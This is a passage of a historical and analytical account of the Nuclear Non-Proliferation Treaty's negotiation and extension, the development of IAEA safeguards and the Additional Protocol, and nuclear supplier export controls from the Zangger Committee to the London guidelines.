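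The two powers wanted the treaty to last forever. West Germany, Italy and Japan did not want to bind themselves indefinitely while the nuclear powers promised so little. This was one of the few points on which American allies pressed harder than the non-aligned states. Italy and Japan suggested letting a party leave if there was no progress on nuclear disarmament within five years. Rusk remarked that Italy seemed to be rejecting the whole idea of non-proliferation. Italy later proposed a fixed term, perhaps 15 or 20 years.

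The Americans settled on holding a conference after the treaty had run for 25 years to decide its future. The Soviets agreed in January 1968 but removed a clause that would have let each party leave freely after the conference. The parties could vote by majority to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but they could not simply let it lapse. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, thought even 25 years was too long, and told Rusk that Australia could not know how its region would develop.

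### Why India refused

India, one of the eight sponsors of Resolution 2028, objected that the treaty lacked the balance the resolution had called for. In April 1968 Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, told an American official that his support would require a freeze on the nuclear powers' forces and stronger guarantees that covered threats as well as attacks. He also wanted the treaty to allow either all nations or none to make peaceful explosives. India had also asked for the same international controls on every party.

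The treaty made the inequality permanent by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested a bomb in 1964, but India could only ever join as a state without nuclear weapons.

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi gave a different reason in private. In December 1967 the Canadian high commissioner warned her that if India refused to sign, Canada's parliament might review its aid to India and its help with nuclear energy. According to an American report of the meeting, she answered that with China at her back and Pakistan nearby, she saw no alternative to keeping the option of making nuclear weapons. According to the disarmament agency's history, a cabinet committee decided on 18 April 1968 that India should not sign the treaty in its present form, apparently because of domestic politics.

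Sarabhai opposed building nuclear explosives, so his objections were not just a cover for a weapons programme. But Gandhi's answer makes it doubtful that a fairer Article VI would have persuaded India to sign. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device and called it a peaceful explosion.

### The vote of 1968 and the extension of 1995

The General Assembly was not certain to back the treaty. In mid-May 1968 the American and Soviet delegations counted only 60 to 80 supporters for their resolution endorsing it. Many African governments resented American pressure to endorse a treaty that South Africa was not prepared to sign. The two powers decided to offer what they called "cosmetic changes", though these included Mexico's improvements to Articles IV and V. They also changed the resolution to "commend" the treaty instead of endorsing it. Twenty more countries,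 13 of them Latin American, then agreed to sponsor the resolution.

On 12 June the Assembly approved the resolution by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and the abstainers included Brazil, France, India and Spain. By the American count, 62 countries signed the treaty on 1 July, the day it opened for signature. It needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The countries with the largest commercial stakes took longer. Italy and the other Euratom states ratified in 1975, and Japan in 1976.

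The conference on the treaty's future met in New York in April and May 1995. The United States and its allies wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely, and more than 100 states sponsored a Canadian proposal to do so. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred successive 25-year terms, which would have kept some pressure on the nuclear powers. On 11 May the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, because a majority clearly supported the extension.

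When the treaty's parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, they also adopted three other texts. One strengthened the review conferences, another called for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and a third listed goals for disarmament, including a full test ban by 1996 and a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and there is still no production treaty. Because the extension has no end date, states without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to withhold another one.

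### One bargain, or a ban with concessions?

People still disagree about what kind of agreement the treaty was. On one view it was a single bargain, in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. If so, nuclear powers that keep large arsenals are not keeping their side of it, and other states have a stronger case for resisting new restrictions. On the other view the treaty was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, a goal that benefits every party whether or not anyone disarms, and Articles IV and VI, on civil technology and disarmament, were added to win support.

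The drafting history mostly fits the second view. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on Articles I and II first, left disarmament to the preamble and refused every specific commitment to it. Rusk and his Soviet counterparts spent far more effort on West Germany than on the complaints of non-aligned states. In 1968, a delegate told the UN General Assembly's First Committee that the Geneva committee had worked quickly only when the aim was to disarm "nations which were already disarmed".

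But a treaty's first drafters do not alone decide what it means. The other governments had asked for a balance of obligations before drafting began, and the two powers changed the text because they needed those governments' votes. At the signing ceremony, Johnson himself named three purposes: stopping proliferation, sharing the benefits of nuclear energy, and committing the nuclear powers to move towards disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice went further, advising that states must conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as pursue them.

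Articles IV and VI are therefore binding terms, though they began as concessions. The bargain was still very uneven. States without nuclear weapons accepted a clear ban and inspectors to check it, while the nuclear powers accepted only a duty to negotiate, with no deadline or inspectors. Governments with something specific to withhold did best. The Euratom countries held back their ratifications and got their own arrangement with the IAEA, while the non-aligned states had mainly their General Assembly votes, which they could use only once.

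## How nuclear inspection was designed and repaired, 1959–1997

The NPT required inspections but did not say how to conduct them. The IAEA had been working on that question since 1959. Its Statute let inspectors go wherever they needed to account for nuclear material, but member governments would not let them use this power without detailed rules. Between 1961 and 1997, the governments agreed on four main versions of those rules.

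### The first rules, 1959–1964

The argument over safeguards began when Japan asked the IAEA for three tonnes of uranium. In January 1959 the agency's staff proposed that Japan submit its reactor drawings, send reports and admit inspectors, with further details to follow. According to Ozga, the Board of Governors rejected the proposal because it wanted to see a complete set of rules, with clear limits, before approving any. Some governors saw no need for safeguards at all. South Africa, a uranium producer, doubted that three tonnes was enough to matter, and India thought a simple pledge from Japan would do.

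In January 1960 the Board asked experts from Brazil, Britain, Czechoslovakia, France, India, the Soviet Union and the United States to redraft the staff's text, according to a document from the National Security Archive. India and four other Asian governments then tried to replace the draft with a voluntary system that each state would run for itself. They failed, and the Board adopted the first rules on 31 January 1961.

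These rules were weak. They covered only reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, a small fraction of what a commercial power station needs. States reported twice a year, and even the largest plants were subject to at most six routine inspections a year. The rules covered plutonium made in a supplied reactor, but not any additional plutonium that a state later bred from that material.

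In 1963 the United States proposed extending the rules to larger reactors, and the Soviet Union, which had opposed strong safeguards, began to change its position. It had fallen out with China and was worried about nuclear development in West Germany and Japan. In February 1964 governments agreed to cover large reactors, give inspectors access at all times, and track plutonium through every later generation.

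### Rules for single facilities, 1965–1968

In 1965 the Board replaced the first rules with a clearer set for reactors of every size. It extended the rules to reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. Inspectors could visit a reactor at any time if it held, used or could make more than about 60 kilograms of plutonium a year, or an equivalent amount of uranium.

Governments disputed what "at any time" meant. Egypt, citing administrative reasons, wanted inspectors to give notice. Japan argued that two announced visits and one unannounced visit a year would normally be enough. The Board kept inspectors' right to arrive without notice but left the practical arrangements to each agreement, so every state could bargain over them. It also adopted the principles that safeguards must not hamper a country's economic or technical development and that inspectors must protect commercial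 secrets. Governments have used both principles ever since to resist inspection.

The main weakness of the 1965 system was that it covered only the plants and materials named in an agreement. A state could run an inspected reactor next to one that no inspector had ever seen. India had an uninspected reactor, which Canada had agreed to supply in 1956. Canada asked for safeguards on the fuel, but India answered that its word was sufficient and hinted that it could go to the Soviet Union instead. Canada gave way, and the reactor later made the plutonium for India's 1974 test.

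### Who wrote the agreement of 1970–71

The NPT required the IAEA to cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, wherever it came from. In April 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to every member state, to write a model agreement for this. It met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971, usually with 40 to 50 states attending. The IAEA's staff supplied a working draft, and the delegates rewrote it clause by clause.

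Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, explained soon afterwards in *Safeguards* (1971) that the delegates had different aims. States that had ratified the treaty and had little nuclear industry wanted a quick result because they had deadlines to meet. Some other governments would have been happy to keep the existing rules. Industrial states that had signed but not ratified wanted new rules. States that had not signed mostly wanted to avoid paying for inspections.

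Delegates did much of the bargaining in restaurants and the governors' lounge. Peter Kelly, a British delegate, recalled receiving a draft marked "MK:0810", which he took to be the author's initials and finishing time. The next morning, Kelly's delegation handed over a reply marked "PK:0635". When the committee finished, the delegates sang a "Safeguards' Song" with the chorus "We Agree!"

One of the more important changes was to the stated purpose of inspection. The staff's draft said that the Agency would apply safeguards "with a view to prevent" diversion. Australia objected that only a state could prevent diversion, and the delegates dropped the phrase. The final text gives the technical aim as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of being caught. This was more honest, since inspectors are unarmed and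 cannot stop anyone from taking plutonium away. It also made their job narrower and more technical, because they now had to measure material rather than judge what a government intended to do with it.

### What the laboratories contributed

The delegates could agree to a system based on measurement partly because laboratories had spent a decade improving the measurements. American plants that made material for bombs had always needed to know where it was, and by 1958 they had reduced their unexplained losses to less than 1 percent a year. In 1959 the US Atomic Energy Commission told its contractors to work on cheaper, more effective and less obtrusive methods of material control. In 1966 the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos started a programme to measure uranium and plutonium by their radiation, so that inspectors would not have to open the containers.

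The idea that shaped the new agreement came from West Germany's nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe. Its scientists argued in 1968 that inspectors could measure nuclear material as it passed through a few "strategic points" and calculate whether any had gone missing in between, without seeing the whole plant. Nobody had yet shown that this would work. The Soviet government rejected the idea at first, but accepted it after West German officials made clear that their country would not otherwise join the treaty.

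### Why industrial states wanted limits

In the committee, West Germany and Japan repeated the worries about industrial secrets and unfair competition that they had raised during the treaty talks. Ryukichi Imai, who worked for the Japan Atomic Power Company and attended much of the committee's work, said his views reflected those of friends in Japanese industry and government. He wrote, alongside Ungerer, that safeguards should not be "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". He wanted them to rely largely on each country's own accounts and on statistics, and thought occasional observations by a human inspector might not be the most reliable evidence.

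The industrial states obtained most of the limits they wanted:

- On routine visits inspectors normally go only to the strategic points, which the state and the IAEA agree on in advance.
- Each type of plant has a maximum number of inspector-days a year.
- A state can refuse to accept a particular inspector.
- A state can insist that the IAEA examine sensitive design drawings on the state's own premises.

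Uranium producers got a concession too. Full safeguards begin only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so mines and ore are outside them. The IAEA held its poorer members' contributions to the cost of safeguards at about the 1971 level.

Japan wanted to go further by abolishing unannounced visits and having the IAEA rely on seals and instruments that the inspected country had installed, but the committee refused. Myron Kratzer, an American official who took part, thought one of the agreement's most important features was that it made full use of national accounting systems but still let inspectors check the results independently. Hungary had warned that so much stress on minimising inspection could make it less effective.

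The limits seem defensible in a plant that a government has declared, because a company can keep the inside of its machinery secret without hiding much about how much plutonium goes in and comes out. They matter more if the government has a second, undeclared plant. Italy's governor said he could not conceive of the Agency having to deal with material that a state had not put on the inventory. An American representative told an IAEA official that the Agency need not look for secret plants, because the United States would tell it about them. The American lawyer Mason Willrich, whom Ozga quotes, had written in 1968 that fully checking compliance with the treaty would require access to every suspected site, and that many governments would probably refuse to join on those terms.

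The IAEA's Board approved the model agreement in April 1971. Sixty-three states without nuclear weapons had ratified the NPT by March 1971, according to the IAEA (1971), and most of them had to conclude agreements with the Agency by the end of February 1972. These are called comprehensive safeguards agreements because they cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear material.

### How inspectors check a plant

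Inspection under a comprehensive agreement works much like an audit. The government declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that holds any. It then divides the plants into material balance areas. Each area is a space with known entrances and exits, such as a reactor building or one section of a fuel factory, where the operator can measure everything that comes in, goes out or stays.

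The operator keeps records, and the government sends reports based on them to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. Inspectors compare the two, then check whether the material matches. At a power reactor this is fairly easy, because the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. At a reprocessing plant or a fuel factory the material is liquid or powder, and somebody has to weigh and analyse it.

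Inspectors do not have time to measure everything, so they take random samples. Suppose a store holds 400 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium, and the inspectors want a 90 percent chance of noticing if 8 kilograms are missing. A thief would have to empty four cans. The number of cans to check is roughly

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where N is the number of cans, β the acceptable chance of missing the theft and d the number of empty cans. With N = 400, β = 0.1 and d = 4, the inspectors need to check about 175. A thief could instead remove a little plutonium from every can, which a quick radiation check might not reveal. Inspectors therefore also measure some cans more precisely and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

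Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating their measurements at every visit. The traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Technicians scratch the inside of the cap and photograph the marks before they issue it. After an inspector removes the seal, technicians compare the marks with the photograph to check whether someone has swapped the seal. Cameras take pictures at intervals of places where fuel might leave, such as the pond where a reactor's used fuel cools. A broken seal or a gap in the pictures gives inspectors a reason to measure again, though neither device can stop a theft.

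### How much is enough for a bomb

The 1971 agreement did not define "significant quantities" or "timely". An advisory group of experts from member states worked out figures between 1975 and 1977.

| Material | Significant quantity | Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
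| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Natural uranium, or uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The quantities are larger than the amount inside a bomb because they allow for material lost during manufacture. A background paper for a London symposium (Pugwash, 1968) put the critical mass, the minimum for an explosive chain reaction, at about 20 kilograms for uranium-235 and less than 6 for plutonium. The significant quantities are useful for planning inspections, as long as nobody assumes that the theft of a smaller amount is harmless.

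### The balance equation and its errors

At least once a year the operator measures everything in a material balance area. The accounts then have to satisfy a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that separates plutonium from used fuel might start the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receive 8,000 in the fuel and ship out 7,900. It should end the year with 400 kilograms. If the operator finds 390, the material unaccounted for is 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity.

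A gap can appear without theft, because some plutonium sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, and every measurement has an error. If the error is 1 percent of the 8,000 kilograms that pass through the plant, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity. A gap of 10 kilograms is therefore ordinary, and inspectors could also find no gap in a year when someone had taken 10 kilograms.

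The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect from the accounts is larger still. If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, inspectors who want to accuse an honest operator no more than once in 20 years can react only to a gap of more than 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kilograms. A real loss would have to be about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of producing a gap that large. The example is realistic, since Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year.

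More accurate measurement helps, but even halving the error would leave an uncertainty of 40 kilograms. Inspectors can also draw up the balance more often. The plant handles about 667 kilograms a month, so a 1 percent error is 6.7 kilograms, slightly less than a significant quantity. This makes a sudden large theft much easier to spot, but it helps less against someone who takes a little every month. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the uncertainty over the year is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kilograms. If they all come from the same badly calibrated instrument, they add up to 80 kilograms again.

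Monthly balances also require the operator to know how much plutonium is inside the tanks and pipes. Companies do not want to stop and empty their plants every month, so modern plants use sensors to estimate the contents while running.

Accounting alone cannot close the gap, so inspectors also watch for the removal of plutonium. They study the plant's design and visit during construction, when they can still see where the pipes go. They install their own instruments on the tanks and cameras at the exits. They can also be present all the time. The 1971 agreement allows 30 × √E inspector-days a year at such a plant, where E is the kilograms of plutonium the plant holds or the kilograms it handles in a year, whichever is greater. For 8,000 kilograms this is about 2,680 days, enough for seven inspectors every day of the year.

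A thief would then have to evade the cameras and sensors as well as falsify the records. This surely makes theft much more likely to be noticed, but nobody can express the improvement in kilograms and subtract it from the 80. For large reprocessing plants, the IAEA's confidence that nobody has taken a bomb's worth of plutonium therefore rests partly on judgement.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

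Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive agreement from 1972. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, people began to ask whether inspectors would have noticed in time if Iraq had misused the reactor. (INFCIRC 153 is the document number of the 1971 agreement.) The US government commissioned a study of what that agreement's drafters had intended, but kept the study classified from 1984 until 1996. The rules did not change, and inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and finding the reactor fuel where it should be.

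Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, and the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its nuclear programme and let the IAEA inspect any site. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. In June inspectors tried to enter a military base at Fallujah and saw lorries leaving by another gate. They followed the lorries and photographed the cargo while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. It contained parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used calutrons at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then largely abandoned them because they consumed so much electricity.

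In July Iraq admitted that it had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, including gas centrifuges. It had built one large calutron plant at Tarmiya and was building another. It had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. In September inspectors found documents describing work on a bomb design. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi guards detained them in a Baghdad car park for four days. Iraq had not made enough fissile material for a weapon, but its programme was far larger than foreign governments had thought.

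The accounts had missed all this because they never included the uranium in the secret plants. An audit compares what a state declares with what inspectors find at the declared places, and those figures agreed. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings close to the ones inspectors visited, but these buildings were not strategic points, so inspectors had no routine right to enter them. The 1971 agreement allowed the IAEA to request a special inspection if it thought its information was insufficient, but the agency had never used this power to look for a secret plant. It would have needed evidence first, and the governments that were supposed to supply that evidence had also missed most of the programme.

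Iraq also planned to cheat with declared material. Bunn notes that it tried to use the highly enriched uranium that other countries had supplied for its research reactors. Iraqi officials began this crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to extract the uranium between two inspections. The war stopped them, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. The next inspection would probably have revealed that the fuel was missing, but by then Iraq might have had most of the material for a bomb.

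### The Additional Protocol

Iraq had accepted inspections of any site because it had lost a war. The IAEA could not give itself the same powers elsewhere, because other governments had to agree to any new inspection measures.

The Board started with changes that needed no new treaty. In 1992 it confirmed that the IAEA could carry out special inspections at undeclared sites, and it told states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, rather than shortly before nuclear material arrived. In 1993 the Agency's staff began a programme called 93+2, because they hoped to finish it in two years, before the NPT conference of 1995. They tested new methods and separated those the IAEA could already use from those that required more legal authority. A committee of member states, Committee 24, negotiated the second group in 1996 and 1997. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck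 (2010) trace the main disputes in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The Board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

| Question | Comprehensive agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What must the state report? | Its nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of equipment such as centrifuges |
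| Where can inspectors go at a declared site? | Normally the strategic points | Any building, on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there |
| Where else can they go? | Nowhere, except for a special inspection | Other places the state has reported, and places the IAEA chooses in order to take environmental samples |

Each change addresses a failure in Iraq. Under a protocol, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door and entered it two hours later. Iraq would also have had to report its factories for centrifuge parts. It would presumably have lied, but analysts could have compared the false report with trade records and satellite pictures.

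Environmental sampling makes short visits much more useful. An inspector wipes surfaces with a piece of cotton, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a single particle shows whether the uranium has been enriched and by how much. Enrichment and reprocessing plants almost always release some particles, which are very hard to clean up completely. Samples from Tuwaitha had already helped to expose Iraq's enrichment work in 1991.

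Companies kept some of their protection. A state can arrange "managed access", which means covering equipment or keeping inspectors away from commercially sensitive areas, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to investigate. The IAEA also agreed not to check every statement in a state's reports systematically, and it needs a reason to request access to most places outside a nuclear site.

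The protocol still does not let inspectors search a country at will. They have to know where to look, and work on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb leaves no uranium particles for them to find. A government can also decline to sign the protocol.

Saudi Arabia has not signed an additional protocol. In November 2026 it was planning a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, the agreement copies the protocol's notice periods of two and 24 hours but applies them only at declared sites. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called this "very satisfactory". The agreement would help inspectors search a declared site like Tuwaitha, but not an undeclared one like Tarmiya.

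### How many states have each agreement

At the end of 2024 the IAEA was applying safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements and 137 of those also had Additional Protocols. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has since added a protocol and that Guinea and Somalia have brought both agreements into force. With those changes, the position in June 2026 was:

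| Type of agreement | States |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 140 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 44 |
| Agreement for particular plants and materials, on the 1965 model | 3 (India, Israel and Pakistan) |
| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | 5 (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) |

The table leaves out North Korea, which expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four states that had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. Only Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan still lack one.

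Many states with comprehensive agreements have hardly any nuclear material. They can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection rules. The Board tightened the protocol's terms more than 20 years ago, but some states still have the old version, and the IAEA says it can draw no conclusions about those states.

If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can try to reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, including any it may not have declared. For 2025, the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 states. It was still evaluating another 63, so for nearly half of the states that had accepted its strongest inspections, it could confirm at most that their declared material was in peaceful use.

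## Export controls among supplier governments after 1974

Inspectors check what a country does with its nuclear material, but most countries first have to buy reactors and fuel from abroad. Article III of the NPT therefore requires safeguards on nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons. The requirement covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing fissile material, but the treaty doesn't list that equipment. A government that applied the phrase strictly risked losing orders to countries that applied it loosely.

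### The first trigger list

In 1971 fifteen governments started meeting in Vienna to agree on how to interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty's export rules. The group became known as the Zangger Committee after its chairman, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. According to the committee's *History*, its members wanted to define the equipment the rules covered and set export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition".

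In 1972 the members of the Zangger Committee agreed on a list of nuclear materials and equipment, including reactors and plants for enrichment, reprocessing and making fuel. It is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. A member that sells a listed item to a state outside the NPT must get the buyer to promise not to use it for nuclear explosives. The buyer must also accept IAEA safeguards and apply the same conditions if it resells the item. In a paper for the NPT's parties, the Zangger Committee (2026) explains that buyers outside the treaty may have accepted no other non-proliferation obligations.

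The agreement was informal, and each government implemented it through its own export law. The members did not announce it until 1974, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to take part. A British file, *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023), shows that Soviet officials were still asking for additions to the list in early 1973.

The list had serious gaps. It covered equipment but not the knowledge needed to build it. Like the IAEA's 1965 rules, it let a buyer run an uninspected plant next to an inspected one. France, a major exporter, took no part because it had refused to sign the NPT.

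### India's promises

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert in Rajasthan. The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones* gives yield estimates of 8 to 12 kilotons. The plutonium came from CIRUS, an uninspected research reactor that Canada had given India as development aid. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) summarises the two countries' agreement of 28 April 1956, under which India provided the site and local labour, Canada paid the external costs, and India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water in return for a similar promise.

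Neither promise specified whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. India insisted that it could, but both suppliers had told India that they disagreed. The State Department warned in 1970 that it would not accept explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes a direct warning from Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau at about the same time.

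In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a telegram sent on the day of the test, the American official Schneider (1974) acknowledged that India did not share the American interpretation. He had also reviewed Indian public statements on nuclear policy and found "no dissimulation". The NPT offered its members the benefits of peaceful explosions, so India's reading was not absurd. But India had known for more than three years how its suppliers understood the promise, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that India now admits it was testing a weapon design.

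Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. A month after the test, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had also been "lousy". The minister asked what the two countries should now tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear technology, and Kissinger apparently had no answer.

### Who wanted to sell

The oil price rise of 1973 had made many governments want nuclear power, and American companies were losing market share. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, reports that between the late 1960s and the late 1970s France's share of nuclear plant exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 to 18 percent, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 percent. The US Atomic Energy Commission helped America's competitors in July 1974, when it stopped signing long-term contracts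 to enrich uranium for foreign customers. Buyers began to doubt that American fuel supplies were reliable and looked for suppliers who would sell them the means to make their own fuel.

On 27 June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight power reactors over 15 years, along with the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) values the deal at about 12 billion marks, which made it the largest single export in German history. The main contractor, a Siemens and AEG joint venture called Kraftwerk Union, wanted to break into a market dominated by General Electric and Westinghouse. Protesters were making it hard to build reactors at home, and the government expected the deal to create more than 100,000 jobs.

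West Germany's economics and research ministries favoured the sale, while its foreign office wanted tighter restrictions. The economics ministry also issued export licences, and the research ministry represented the country at the IAEA, so officials who wanted more exports also administered the export controls.

Brazil had asked for gas centrifuges, but Britain and the Netherlands, which shared that technology with the Germans through their joint company, Urenco, vetoed its export. The Germans instead offered the jet nozzle, an experimental method that separates isotopes by forcing gas around a tight curve. Their chief negotiator argued that the method used so much electricity that Brazil would find it hard to misuse. Bandarra points out that South Africa later used nozzle technology to make nuclear explosives.

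France's atomic energy commission (CEA) had contracts to build reprocessing plants in Pakistan and South Korea. Prime Minister Jacques Chirac supported its exports. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was more worried about proliferation and wanted better relations with Washington, but the CEA largely controlled nuclear export policy until 1976.

### How Washington pressed the sellers

The Americans did best where they could put pressure on the buyer or had something to offer the seller. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, and American officials made it withdraw from its contract with the CEA. Giscard allowed this despite strong opposition from the CEA and Chirac's party. After Chirac resigned in August 1976, Giscard set up a council to approve nuclear exports, and France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants and also agreed to cancel the one for Pakistan.

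Sarkar thinks that the United States had less success with West Germany because it had little to offer in return. The Soviet Union also pressed West Germany to revise the Brazilian deal, according to a magazine article relayed in the Wilson Center's *Cable no. 319* (1977). The West German government kept the agreement and pointed to the IAEA safeguards that Brazil had accepted. The Wilson Center reports that officials interviewed for a study of the deal recalled these safeguards as stricter than the NPT required. But the safeguards applied to what the Germans supplied, and Brazil also ran a separate military programme that became public only in the 1980s. The State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* warned that Brazilians saw American pressure as an attempt to keep their country dependent.

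With the Symington amendment of 1976, Congress also threatened to cut off American aid to countries that bought or sold enrichment or reprocessing plants without safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear activities. A 1978 law made these full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports.

The United States had its own stake in nuclear exports, since it was negotiating to sell the Shah of Iran six to eight reactors. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes an American draft of May 1976 that would have let Iran reprocess American fuel if Washington chose not to buy it back. Kissinger publicly recommended multinational ownership of reprocessing plants but privately called the idea a "fraud", because a host country could throw its partners out.

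### The secret meetings in London

Competition made it hard for any government to act alone, since a country that refused a sale might lose it to another supplier. In August 1974 Kissinger decided to bring the main exporters together. He told his staff that he was reluctant to have the United States "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" when other countries had more reason to worry. He chose a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states over a large public conference.

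The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows how much the supplier talks depended on French participation. West Germany would not attend without France, and Japan was unlikely to. French officials feared joining what looked like a cartel, but they equally feared being left out. They set three conditions, which Kissinger accepted in April 1975: the group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not affect existing contracts, and its meetings would be confidential. A week later, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany met in London. The group became known as the London Club and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

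The seven supplier governments quickly agreed on most of the rules but not on full-scope safeguards. Canada, after its experience in India, wanted every buyer to accept them. France objected that this was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on countries that had not signed the treaty. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reports that British officials thought four of the seven governments supported the idea and two more would follow if France did. France's opposition was enough to block the proposal because the group decided by consensus. Trudeau complained to Kissinger about the "role of crass business interests", which he said regarded proliferation as insoluble and wanted to get on with selling.

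### What the guidelines require

The members settled their guidelines in November 1975 and let the IAEA publish them in February 1978, by which time the group had grown to fifteen. The guidelines built on the Zangger Committee's work:

| Question | Zangger Committee, 1974 | London guidelines, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Does France take part? | No | Yes |
| Which buyers do the conditions cover? | States without nuclear weapons outside the NPT | All states without nuclear weapons |
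| What is on the list? | Nuclear material and equipment | Also technology, such as the know-how to run a centrifuge plant |
| What must the IAEA inspect? | The supplied items and the material that comes from them | Much the same, not everything the buyer has |
| Are there extra rules for enrichment and reprocessing? | No | Exporters should show "restraint", and a supplied enrichment plant may not go above 20 percent without the seller's consent |

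A seller must also get the buyer's government to promise not to make nuclear explosives, to guard the material against theft, and to pass on the conditions if it resells anything. Members should consult one another about sensitive cases. George Vest, the American official who handled the negotiations, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself.

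The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty, so its guidelines are not binding under international law. Each government writes the group's list into its own export rules, and a company needs a licence from that government to export a listed item. Other members can object to the government's decision but cannot overrule it. In the 1990s, for example, some members thought Russia was breaking its commitments by supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant.

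After September 1977 the full group did not meet for more than 13 years. France saw no need for more meetings and expected them to anger developing countries. President Jimmy Carter had started a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, hoping to persuade other governments to give up reprocessing. Stewart argues that this left the group's work unfinished just as Pakistan was finding a way around its controls.

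### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. He passed centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1974 and went home the next year to run its enrichment programme. He bought the parts for an enrichment plant separately, from companies in Urenco's European supply chain. Many of these companies sold ordinary industrial goods that were not on the trigger list.

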